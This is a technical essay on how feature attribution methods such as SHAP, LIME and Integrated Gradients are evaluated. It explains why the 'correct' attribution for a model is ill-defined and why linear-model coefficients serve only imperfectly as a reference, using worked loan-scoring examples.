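# Ground truth for feature attributions, and linear-model coefficients as a substitute

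## Feature attributions and linear models

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input to a machine-learning model, for how much that input mattered to the model's output. The inputs, called features, might be income, debt and missed payments for a model that scores loan applications, and are pixels for an image classifier. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which are procedures for producing such a list for a given model, but the results agree poorly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features and 0 no relation.

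Attributions need to be checked for correctness, and one popular way is to run the attribution method on a linear model, whose fitted coefficients seem to provide the right answer.

### One loan decision

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying, compared with an average of 70% across applicants, and the bank turns her down. An attribution for that prediction might assign −22 percentage points to her missed payments, −11 to her debt and +3 to her income. These add up to −30, the difference between her prediction and the average. Only some attribution methods guarantee that the numbers add up this way.

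Lenders have a practical reason to want such lists, because adverse-action notices under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act must tell refused applicants why they were refused. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) includes these notices among the regulatory demands for explanation.

The applicant's list is a local attribution, because it concerns one prediction. A global attribution describes the model as a whole, such as how much it depends on missed payments across all applicants. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that is important globally may be unimportant for a particular case, and the other way round. For example, missed payments could be the most influential feature over a year of applications but make almost no difference to someone whose income is so low that the model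 would have given her a poor score anyway.

The terms "local" and "global" are not quite standard. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses "local" for the effect of an infinitesimally small change to the input and "global" for a feature's effect measured against a baseline, a set of input values that stands for the feature's absence. Both are local in the more common sense used here, since both concern a single input.

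### The methods

Seven methods recur in this literature. Below, f is the model whose output the method explains, x is the input, and x_i is the value of feature i.

The **gradient** method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, ∂f/∂x_i, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear model, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel, and then treated a neural network as roughly linear near a given image. Because the method was derived from linear models, testing it on one somewhat favours it. Their saliency maps keep only the absolute value of the derivative, so they can't show whether a pixel counted for or against a class.

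**Gradient × Input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. A feature whose value is zero therefore gets an attribution of zero, however the model uses it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that if black is encoded as zero, a black ball on a white background never appears in the attribution map.

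Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad after noticing that a network's derivatives can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. The method makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond 50 copies. Their formula averages signed gradients, while Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values inside the average. The two versions differ wherever a derivative changes sign within the range of the noise.

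**Integrated Gradients.** A gradient can be zero at an input where the feature affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving the feature from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b to the input and multiplying by the feature's change, x_i − b_i. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and the change is 2, so the feature gets an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b). The user has to choose the baseline, which is often an all-black picture for images and might be the average applicant for loans.

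**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The small model's coefficients are the attribution, and LIME caps their number to keep the list short enough to read.

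**SHAP**, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction (70% in the loan example) and reveals the features one at a time, recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The order can matter, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order (three features have six). These averages are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a group's earnings among its members, and they add up to the difference between the average prediction and the actual one. Calculating them requires a separate choice of what to substitute for features that are not yet known. Chen and colleagues survey 24 algorithms that differ in that choice and in how they estimate the averages.

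**Permutation importance** is the only global method of the seven. It shuffles one feature across the dataset, so that each applicant gets somebody else's debt figure, and measures how much worse the predictions become. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses the result as the model's expected loss after shuffling divided by its expected loss before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubled. Unlike the other six methods, permutation importance requires the recorded outcomes (who repaid).

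The methods need different kinds of access to the model. The four gradient methods need useful derivatives, which rules out the tree-based models common in lending, whereas LIME, SHAP and permutation importance need only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. However, shuffling debts to compute permutation importance pairs small incomes with debts that no small earner in the data had. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation measures become misleading when a flexible model is used with correlated features such as income and debt.

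People also confuse LIME's guarantees with SHAP's. *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020), which applies LIME to a tree-based credit model, lists as one of LIME's advantages that the individual impacts sum to the total. SHAP has that property by construction, but LIME does not guarantee it, according to Lundberg and Lee's analysis. With LIME's usual settings, the small linear model need not reproduce the prediction it is supposed to explain.

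### Linear and logistic regression

A linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_d x_d

The weight w_i is the coefficient of feature i. It is the change in the prediction when feature i increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed, and it is the same for every input. The feature's contribution is the product w_i x_i, which depends on the input. The usual way to fit the model is to choose the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors on the training data.

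Repayment is a yes-or-no matter, and a weighted sum can easily come out below 0 or above 1, where it makes no sense as a probability. Logistic regression deals with this by letting the sum predict the logit instead, which is the logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability of repayment, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The model is then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d

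and to get back from a logit z to a probability one computes p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The usual way to fit the coefficients is to look for those under which the recorded outcomes are most probable.

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a logistic regression, and the fitted equation, with money in thousands, is

logit = 1.0 + 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 20 and two missed payments has a logit of 1.0 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.4, which is a probability of about 40%. Removing one missed payment raises the logit by 0.8 to 0.4, a probability of about 60%. For a much safer applicant with a logit of 3 and a probability of 95.3%, removing one missed payment also raises the logit by 0.8, but the probability only rises to 97.8%. The coefficient gives the exact change in logit for both applicants, but not the change in probability, which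 also depends on the starting logit. Anyone who runs an attribution method on a logistic regression therefore has to decide whether the method should explain the logit or the probability.

People understandably treat linear models as self-explanatory, since each feature enters through a single number and nothing else goes on inside. Lundberg and Lee hold that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect the products of coefficients and feature values to debug a linear model's predictions. But Ribeiro and colleagues observe that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, no reader can be expected to understand why the model made a prediction, even if they can inspect every weight. That limit comes from human attention, and the coefficients still describe the function exactly.

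### Faithfulness

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the explained model does. Faithfulness concerns only the model, but it is easily confused with accuracy about the data or with how sensible an explanation looks.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an attribution that looks absurd to a human reader but describes the classifier accurately. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had in fact picked up on the headers of the posts. This pattern was present in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An attribution that highlighted theological vocabulary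 instead would have looked more plausible to the reader but hidden the classifier's reliance on headers.

Plausibility is how well an attribution fits what a human reader expects. The newsgroup case shows why it is a poor substitute for faithfulness, but researchers have used it as one, often because they had nothing better. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad partly by whether the highlighted pixels fell on the object rather than the background, though they conceded that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might accurately show how the network works.

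An attribution can be faithful to a model without being true of the data. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features. One bank's model might rely mainly on income and another's on debt, with the same accuracy. Faithful attributions for the two models would then disagree, and neither would establish which feature "really" predicts repayment.

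An attribution is even less able to settle what causes repayment. If debt gets −11 points, those points describe a number the model received and don't show whether paying off her debt would make the applicant a better risk. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

### Testing a method on a linear model

Faithfulness is what an evaluation of attribution methods ought to measure, and for a trained neural network nobody has a record of the faithful answer to compare with. A fitted regression appears to supply one. The evaluation goes like this:

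1. Fit a linear or logistic regression to a dataset.
2. Read off the coefficients and turn them into a reference attribution, the list that will count as correct.
3. Run the attribution method on the fitted regression, as if it were any other model.
4. Score how closely the method's output matches the reference, for instance by correlating the two lists or by counting how many of their top features coincide.

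The procedure takes little effort and needs no human judges, and the evaluator knows the explained model completely. The problem is in the second step, because the ranking of features depends on whether the evaluator compares coefficients or contributions. In the loan model above, debt has a larger coefficient than income (0.05 against 0.04 in absolute size), but for the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, income makes the larger contribution (1.2 against 1.0). Two evaluators who fit the same regression could therefore disagree about whether a method ranked the features correctly.

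## Why the correct attribution for a trained model is unknown

Nobody can look up how much an applicant's debt contributed to the score a neural network gave her, for two reasons that people often confuse. First, nobody knows how to extract the contributions from the network. Second, "the contribution of debt" has several incompatible meanings, and seeing every parameter of the model doesn't help to choose between them.

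### Access

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes the access problem as a contradiction. To check an attribution method directly, an evaluator would need the true importance of every feature for every prediction. But if the evaluator could extract those numbers from the model, the model would not be a black box and nobody would need an attribution method. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this contradiction the "paradox of explanation evaluation".

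The bank may well have all the network's weights and be able to run it on any input, but it has no way to get from millions of weights to a statement such as "debt lowered her score by 11 points". Better tools for inspecting networks might help, but their builders would have to know which quantity to look for, and that is unclear even for a model whose workings are fully visible.

### One product, four answers

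Take the model f(x) = x1 · x2 and the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. How much did each feature contribute?

The gradient is (3, 2), because a tiny increase in x1 raises the output by three times as much, and a tiny increase in x2 raises it by twice as much. Another approach is to remove one feature at a time by setting it to zero. Removing either one takes the output from 6 to 0, so each feature gets an attribution of 6.

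A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is revealed, taken over every order of revealing the features from a baseline. From (0, 0), the first feature revealed adds nothing because the other is still zero, and the second adds 6, so averaging over the two orders gives (3, 3). From (1, 1), where the output is 1, revealing x1 first adds 1 and revealing it second adds 3, for an average of 2. For x2, the changes are 2 and 4, for an average of 3. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as Shapley values on this function from both baselines.

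| Definition | x1 | x2 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | x1 |
| Removing one feature at a time, baseline zero | 6 | 6 | tie |
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | x2 |

So the definitions disagree even about which feature matters more. Much of the disagreement comes from the interaction, the part of the output that the features produce only jointly. Measured from (0, 0), the whole 6 is joint. One-at-a-time removal assigns all of it to each feature, so its attributions add up to 12, while Shapley values split it in half. Measured from (1, 1), the output rises by 5. x1 alone accounts for 1, x2 alone accounts for 2, and the remaining 2 is joint.

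The formula x1 · x2 doesn't specify a baseline or a rule for dividing a joint effect. It also doesn't specify whether the user wants a rate of change, the effect of a removal, or a share of a total. Each row of the table is correct for some users. Someone considering a small increase in x1 should use the gradient of 3, while someone who wants to know what would happen if x1 were set to zero should use the 6.

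### Axioms

Researchers have tried to narrow the choice with axioms, which are conditions they think any reasonable attribution should meet. The best known is completeness, the adding-up property that Integrated Gradients and SHAP share. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions must add up to 6, so the gradient (3 + 2 = 5) and one-at-a-time removal (6 + 6 = 12) both fail. But a user who wants to know what a small change would do has no reason to require completeness.

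Two methods can also give different attributions that both sum to the model's output. For x1² · x2 at the input (2, 3), where the output is 12, Shapley values from a zero baseline are (6, 6) and Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4). In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) mention an earlier example in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ. The people who discovered that example found it unclear which method was correct.

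A uniqueness theorem in game theory shows that Shapley values are the only way to divide a group's earnings that satisfies a short list of axioms. The theorem applies to a game whose payoffs are already fixed. For a model, the payoffs are the outputs with some features absent, and computing them requires choosing what absence means. For example, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) give two different games, each with its own unique solution.

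Axioms can also require an answer that looks wrong. Cai and colleagues give the function (x1 − x2)² at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features, which they regard as a failure because both features influence the output. Setting either one to zero raises the output from 0 to 1. But the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, and the two features are interchangeable. Any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike must therefore assign zero to both, as Shapley values do.

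### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions from a broad class of methods, those that are complete and linear, can fail to reveal even simple facts about a model. "Linear" here describes the method, not the explained model. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

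The user in the theorem wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value, such as whether a somewhat larger income would raise or lower the applicant's score. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to decide between the two possibilities. Sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects one behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it detects the other, each measured on the model where it is lowest. According to the theorem, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

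It needs two further assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in either of the two ways inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear everywhere else. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly.

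A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's is 30. Completeness forces the attribution to equal the output at 30 minus the output at 0. One model rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 at an income of 30 and keeps rising. Another rises from 0 to 0.8 at an income of 20 and then falls, passing 0.6 at 30. Income gets an attribution of 0.6 in both, although earning more would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. The proof shows that one can always build such pairs, because completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant's income, and that behaviour can be adjusted to produce any attribution.

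The theorem shows that a positive SHAP value does not in general imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and that a value of zero does not imply that the output ignores the feature. It doesn't show that these inferences fail for a particular bank's network, and trained networks might be much better behaved than the ones in the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against assuming tameness. For a family of very simple one-feature curves, a·xⁿ − x with a random a, they found that under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five tabular, three image) and measured the true local behaviour by moving one feature up and down by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random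 guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. No method did noticeably better than guessing on images, but each feature there was a single pixel, which usually has very little effect to detect.

The theorem still allows users to answer many specific questions about a model. The gradient, where it exists, reliably describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, users can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to find out whether a 5% change in some features can move the output by more than 1%, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. With one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so reaching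 90% with ten features takes roughly 20,000.

A precisely specified question about a model therefore has a correct answer, though finding it sometimes takes a lot of computation. The question "How important was debt?" is too vague to have a correct answer.

### Deleting features

Evaluators mostly use indirect checks that need no reference attribution, rather than starting from a specified question. The most popular check is to delete the features a method ranked highest and see whether the output changes. For an image, the evaluator replaces the top-ranked pixels a few at a time and plots the model's confidence. A fast drop counts in the method's favour, and the area under the curve is the deletion score. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels first.

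A network can't accept an image with missing pixels, so they have to be replaced with something, such as black, the average colour, random noise or a blur. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested over 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier and found that the methods' ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the replacement used.

They also proved that this happens with linear models. If the evaluator replaces features with zero, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, among others, get the best possible deletion scores. If the evaluator instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. The results differ because zeroing a feature removes its contribution, while adding noise moves the logit in proportion to the feature's coefficient. In the logistic regression for loans, the applicant's income contributed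 more than her debt, but adding noise moves the logit by 0.02 on average for income and 0.025 for debt, so debt looks more important under noise.

Insertion rankings vary much less with the replacement, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of a method's insertion score comes from images very unlike anything in the training data. They think the rankings look stable because every run starts from such an image, and the method that most quickly makes it resemble the training data scores highest. None of the standard replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the images close to normal.

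Deleting features can produce a strange input that changes the prediction, even when the deleted features are irrelevant. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches flips the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The classifier systematically leaned towards "healthy" on masked scans. An evaluator who deleted those patches would conclude that they were important evidence for the tumour.

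The bias may be partly correctable. Sridhar and colleagues added a small linear correction to the classifier's outputs, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. This often worked as well as retraining the whole model. However, the attributions then describe the corrected classifier, which differs slightly from the one the hospital was using.

The same problem is easier to state for tabular data, where some combinations of values are impossible. In records of network traffic, for instance, a maximum can't be smaller than the corresponding mean. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) adapted four attribution methods to account for such rules when querying the model, and scored the original and adapted versions by replacing top-ranked features with their averages.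 LIME's faithfulness score changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons. For the neural networks, LIME's average score fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.57 to 0.43, moving it from second place to third. The adapted LIME also differs from the original in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole change in its score.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also prove that if a deletion test feeds the model impossible records and the score depends on the model's outputs for them, then the model's behaviour on possible records doesn't determine the score. Two intrusion detectors that agree on every record that could occur might still get different scores.

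Even with a perfect replacement, deletion tests would be partly circular, because they favour methods that compute something close to what the test measures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion when the score tracks the predicted probability, because the method measures the effect of zeroing features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and ranks features by directly optimising the area under the deletion and insertion curves. Sarpong and Commey observe a similar circularity in checking whether attributions add up to the change in output, since every complete method passes automatically.

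If these tests all measured faithfulness, they should agree with each other. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared six faithfulness metrics on image classifiers and found that no two were significantly correlated across all the models and datasets.

### Retraining after deletion

One way to deal with the strange inputs is to train a model on them. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), in which the evaluator deletes the top-ranked features from every training example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. If the attribution method is good, the drop should be large.

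Many popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random. Cai and colleagues reproduced this result in 2025 on three image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random deletion. The ranking of the three methods also changed, with Integrated Gradients first on one dataset and last on another.

One explanation is that ROAR leaves in the features with negative attributions, and these can reveal the class. Suppose floppy ears count as evidence for "dog" but also appear in some pictures of cats. The ears get a positive attribution in the dog pictures, so the evaluator deletes them there, but they get a negative one in the cat pictures and stay. After deletion only cats have floppy ears, so the retrained model can use the ears to recognise cats with certainty. The attribution method then gets a bad score even though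 it described the original model correctly.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of deleting them. In their small-scale experiments, Integrated Gradients consistently ranked first under this approach, as they expected from theory. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the experiment would be unnecessary if theory could establish which method is best. In a larger test on a transformer-based image classifier, Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from random under their new schemes.

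Akhavan Rahnama points out a more basic problem with retraining, which is that the new model may not represent the model the evaluator set out to explain. For example, if two features carry much the same information and the evaluator deletes one, the retrained model can use the other without losing accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on the deleted feature.

### Randomising the model

Another check replaces some or all of a network's weights with random ones. If the attributions barely change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. Akhavan Rahnama describes an influential 2018 study in which most of the methods tested on neural networks gave similar results before and after randomisation, but objects that a partly randomised network might still make meaningful predictions. The evidence for that objection concerns networks trained on wrong labels, which differs from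 randomising weights, so I would not rely on it heavily.

Randomisation can expose a method that ignores the model, but it can't show which of the other methods gives the right answer. Replacing x1 · x2 with an unrelated function, for example, will generally change the gradient, the removal effects and the Shapley values, so all three pass the test even though they disagree about the original function.

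### Asking people

An evaluator can also show people the attributions and ask them to predict what the model will do. Accurate attributions should help people learn to predict it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption with 200 participants.

Each participant saw jagged curves and had to guess whether an AI would put them in class A or class B. The class depended on a short stretch of the curve that contained either a peak or a valley, and a heat map supposedly marked that stretch. For some participants the heat map was exact, and for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. The researchers used no actual AI, because they needed to know the correct explanation and could not have known it for a trained model.

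| Share of the highlighted area that was right | Participants' average accuracy (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Large errors in the heat maps clearly hurt people's performance, but the test couldn't meaningfully separate the two worst conditions, and the comparison between the two best was inconclusive. An evaluator who relied on people to compare methods could easily miss the difference between one that was 70% right and one that was 55% right. Many people also stayed near chance even with perfect heat maps. Of the 51 who had them, only 14 could name the pattern that determined the class, and 31 named a wrong one.

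The opposite error can occur with ordinary photographs. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier image study in which participants often succeeded despite poor heat maps, apparently because they could recognise the pictures unaided.

### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama sorts evaluations of local attributions into five groups. Robustness measures include deletion tests and tests of whether an attribution stays stable when the input changes slightly. A second group compares attributions with the rule that generated a synthetic dataset, and a third compares them with a reference taken from a simple, interpretable model. The other two groups are model randomisation and human evaluation.

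Akhavan Rahnama argues that all the groups except references from interpretable models share a flaw called the blame problem. When a method scores badly, the evaluator can't tell whether the method or the model is at fault (or, in human evaluation, the people).

Stability tests show most clearly that a poor score can come from the model's behavior rather than a flaw in the attribution method. If an input lies right next to a classifier's decision boundary, a little noise can change the prediction completely. The attributions then change a lot as well, and the method gets a poor stability score. But the model does behave abruptly there, so an attribution that stayed the same might be less faithful. With synthetic data, the model may never have learned the rule that generated the data, and a faithful attribution then won't match that rule.

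Akhavan Rahnama illustrates deletion with a photo of an indigo bunting. LIME marks the bird's body as important, but when the evaluator blanks out the body, the network still predicts a bird. Akhavan Rahnama's explanation is that the network is an inaccurate oracle. I don't find that entirely convincing, since an attribution is supposed to describe the network as it is, mistakes included. A better objection to deletion is that the network's output for a photo with the body blanked out is poor evidence of how it processed the original.

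Bad scores are open to the same doubt. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score was lower than that of a random ranking. The test filled in missing features with random draws from a normal distribution. SHAP may have ranked the features badly, or the classifiers may have responded erratically to rows full of random numbers, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

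According to Akhavan Rahnama, references from interpretable models avoid this ambiguity because the evaluator takes them from the explained model itself, without altering the model or its inputs. If an attribution method's output doesn't match the reference, the model is not the cause. This is the best argument for testing attribution methods on linear and logistic regressions, and it does deal with the access problem.

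Using a linear model only partly solves the problem of defining the correct attribution. A weighted sum has no interactions, so there is no joint effect to divide among features, but the evaluator must still choose between coefficients and contributions as the reference. A mismatch may therefore mean only that the attribution and the reference measure different things.

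## From coefficients to a reference attribution

A linear model seems to remove both obstacles, because anyone can read its coefficients and it has no joint effects to divide among features. Moving feature i from b to a changes the output by w_i (a − b), regardless of the other features' values.

The evaluator still has to choose between a rate of change (w_i) and an amount of change, and an amount requires a starting value b. Evaluators have made these choices differently since 2016.

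### How the practice developed

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early version of the test when they introduced LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews as positive or negative, using one dataset of 2,000 book reviews and another of 2,000 DVD reviews. They restricted both kinds of model to at most 10 words per prediction, so they knew exactly which words mattered to the model for each review. They let each attribution method select up to 10 words and scored it by recall, the share of the model's words that it selected. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models on both datasets. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left a tree's prediction unchanged.

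The reference in that experiment was a set of words without order, signs or sizes, so a method could select all the right words, get every sign wrong and still have perfect recall. But Ribeiro and colleagues didn't have to choose between coefficients and contributions. If a word appears in the review and has a nonzero coefficient, its contribution is also nonzero, so both quantities give the same set.

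In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) fitted logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers to 20 tabular datasets. They compared the output of LIME, SHAP and a permutation method with a numerical reference, the terms that each model adds up. For logistic regression, the term for feature i is its contribution, w_i x_i. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, and its term is the logarithm of how much more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other. That term is zero when the value is equally likely in both classes, whereas w_i x_i is zero when the value itself is zero, so "no contribution" means different things for the two models.

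Other researchers have extended the idea to decision trees. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) describes one approach, which follows an input down the tree and credits each feature with the change in impurity (how mixed the classes are) at the splits that use it.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) returned to coefficients in *OpenXAI*, a public benchmark with eight datasets, six attribution methods and two trained models per dataset, a logistic regression and a neural network. For the logistic regressions, the benchmark treats the coefficients as the correct attribution for every input. Users can score a new method with a few lines of code and may never notice this choice, because the main text discusses ground truth mostly in connection with synthetic data and the definition for logistic regressions is in an appendix.

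Coefficients were still used as a reference in 2025. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) define the "golden set" of a linear model as all features whose coefficients exceed some threshold in absolute value. A method's recall is the share of those features to which it gives a large enough attribution. This returns to the word lists of 2016, but features are now included based on the size of their coefficients.

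### Preparing the features and fitting the model

The evaluator starts by deciding how to write the features down. These decisions can change the reference even when every prediction stays the same.

A coefficient depends on the units of its feature. In the loan model, income in thousands has a coefficient of 0.04. If the bank records income in tens of thousands instead, the coefficient becomes 0.4 and exceeds the 0.05 for debt. The contribution doesn't change, because an income of 30 becomes an income of 3, and the coefficient times the income is 1.2 either way.

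A feature's contribution depends on which of its values is coded as zero. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining a man's prediction from a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. If men are coded as 0, the contribution of his gender is zero, which suggests that being male has no effect on the prediction. In an equivalent model that codes men as 1, the contribution is −10. The intercept changes to compensate, so both models give the same prediction for everyone.

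When fitting a linear model, most software penalizes large coefficients to keep the model from fitting noise in the training data. With this penalty, rescaling a feature changes the model's predictions as well as its coefficients, because features that need larger coefficients are penalized more. Correlated features can also make the coefficients unstable, but the coefficients still describe exactly what the fitted model does, which is all the reference attribution requires.

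### Logit or probability

For a logistic regression, the evaluator must also choose between attributing the logit and attributing the probability, and on the probability scale the features interact again. Suppose the baseline logit is 0, a probability of 50%, and two features each add 2 to the logit. Revealing one feature raises the probability to 88%, and then revealing the other raises it to 98%. The first feature revealed adds 38 percentage points and the second adds only 10, so the evaluator again needs a rule for dividing their joint effect.

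Rates of change are easier to convert, because the derivative of the probability with respect to feature i is p(1 − p) w_i, the coefficient multiplied by a number that is the same for all features. The ranking and signs therefore don't change, but the sizes depend on the applicant. The multiplier is 0.24 for the applicant with a 40% chance of repaying and about 0.045 for the safe applicant at 95.3%.

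Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues chose the logit because it splits exactly into one term per feature. They also had LIME and SHAP explain the logit instead of the probability. This step is easy to forget because Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME for classifiers in terms of the probability. An evaluator who compares LIME's explanation of the probability with logit contributions will count a difference of scale as an error in LIME.

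In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) also recommend explaining the score that comes before the probability. They interpret this score as the evidence for or against a class. Using the logit makes the test much cleaner, but lenders and applicants mostly want to know about the probability, and a method that does well on the logit might do worse on the probability.

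### Four candidate references

After settling on the output, the evaluator chooses which quantity counts as the attribution. Suppose a linear model has three features, no intercept and coefficients of (2, −1, 0.5), and the input to explain is (0.2, 1.5, 4). Across the dataset, the features have means of (0, 1, 4) and standard deviations of (0.1, 1, 4). The standard deviation measures how far a feature's values typically are from their mean.

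| Candidate | Formula | Question it answers | x1, x2, x3 | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | w_i | How fast does the output change as the feature changes? | 2, −1, 0.5 | x1 |
| Contribution | w_i x_i | How much does the feature add to the output, compared with a value of zero? | 0.4, −1.5, 2 | x3 |
| Centred contribution | w_i (x_i − mean) | How much does the feature add, compared with its average value? | 0.4, −0.5, 0 | x2 |
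| Standardised coefficient | w_i × standard deviation | How much does a typical difference in the feature change the output? | 0.2, −1, 2 | x3 |

Each of the three features ranks first under at least one candidate. x1 has the largest coefficient, but its values hardly vary, so a typical difference in x1 moves the output by only 0.2. x3 makes the largest contribution, but its value of 4 is exactly average, so it doesn't make the output differ from that of an average input. x2 is half a unit above its average, which lowers the output by 0.5, the largest effect of any feature's difference from its average.

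Here the contributions and the standardised coefficients happen to rank the features in the same order, which is the reverse of the order given by the raw coefficients. A method that reproduced the contributions perfectly would therefore have a rank correlation of −1 with the raw coefficients, the worst possible score.

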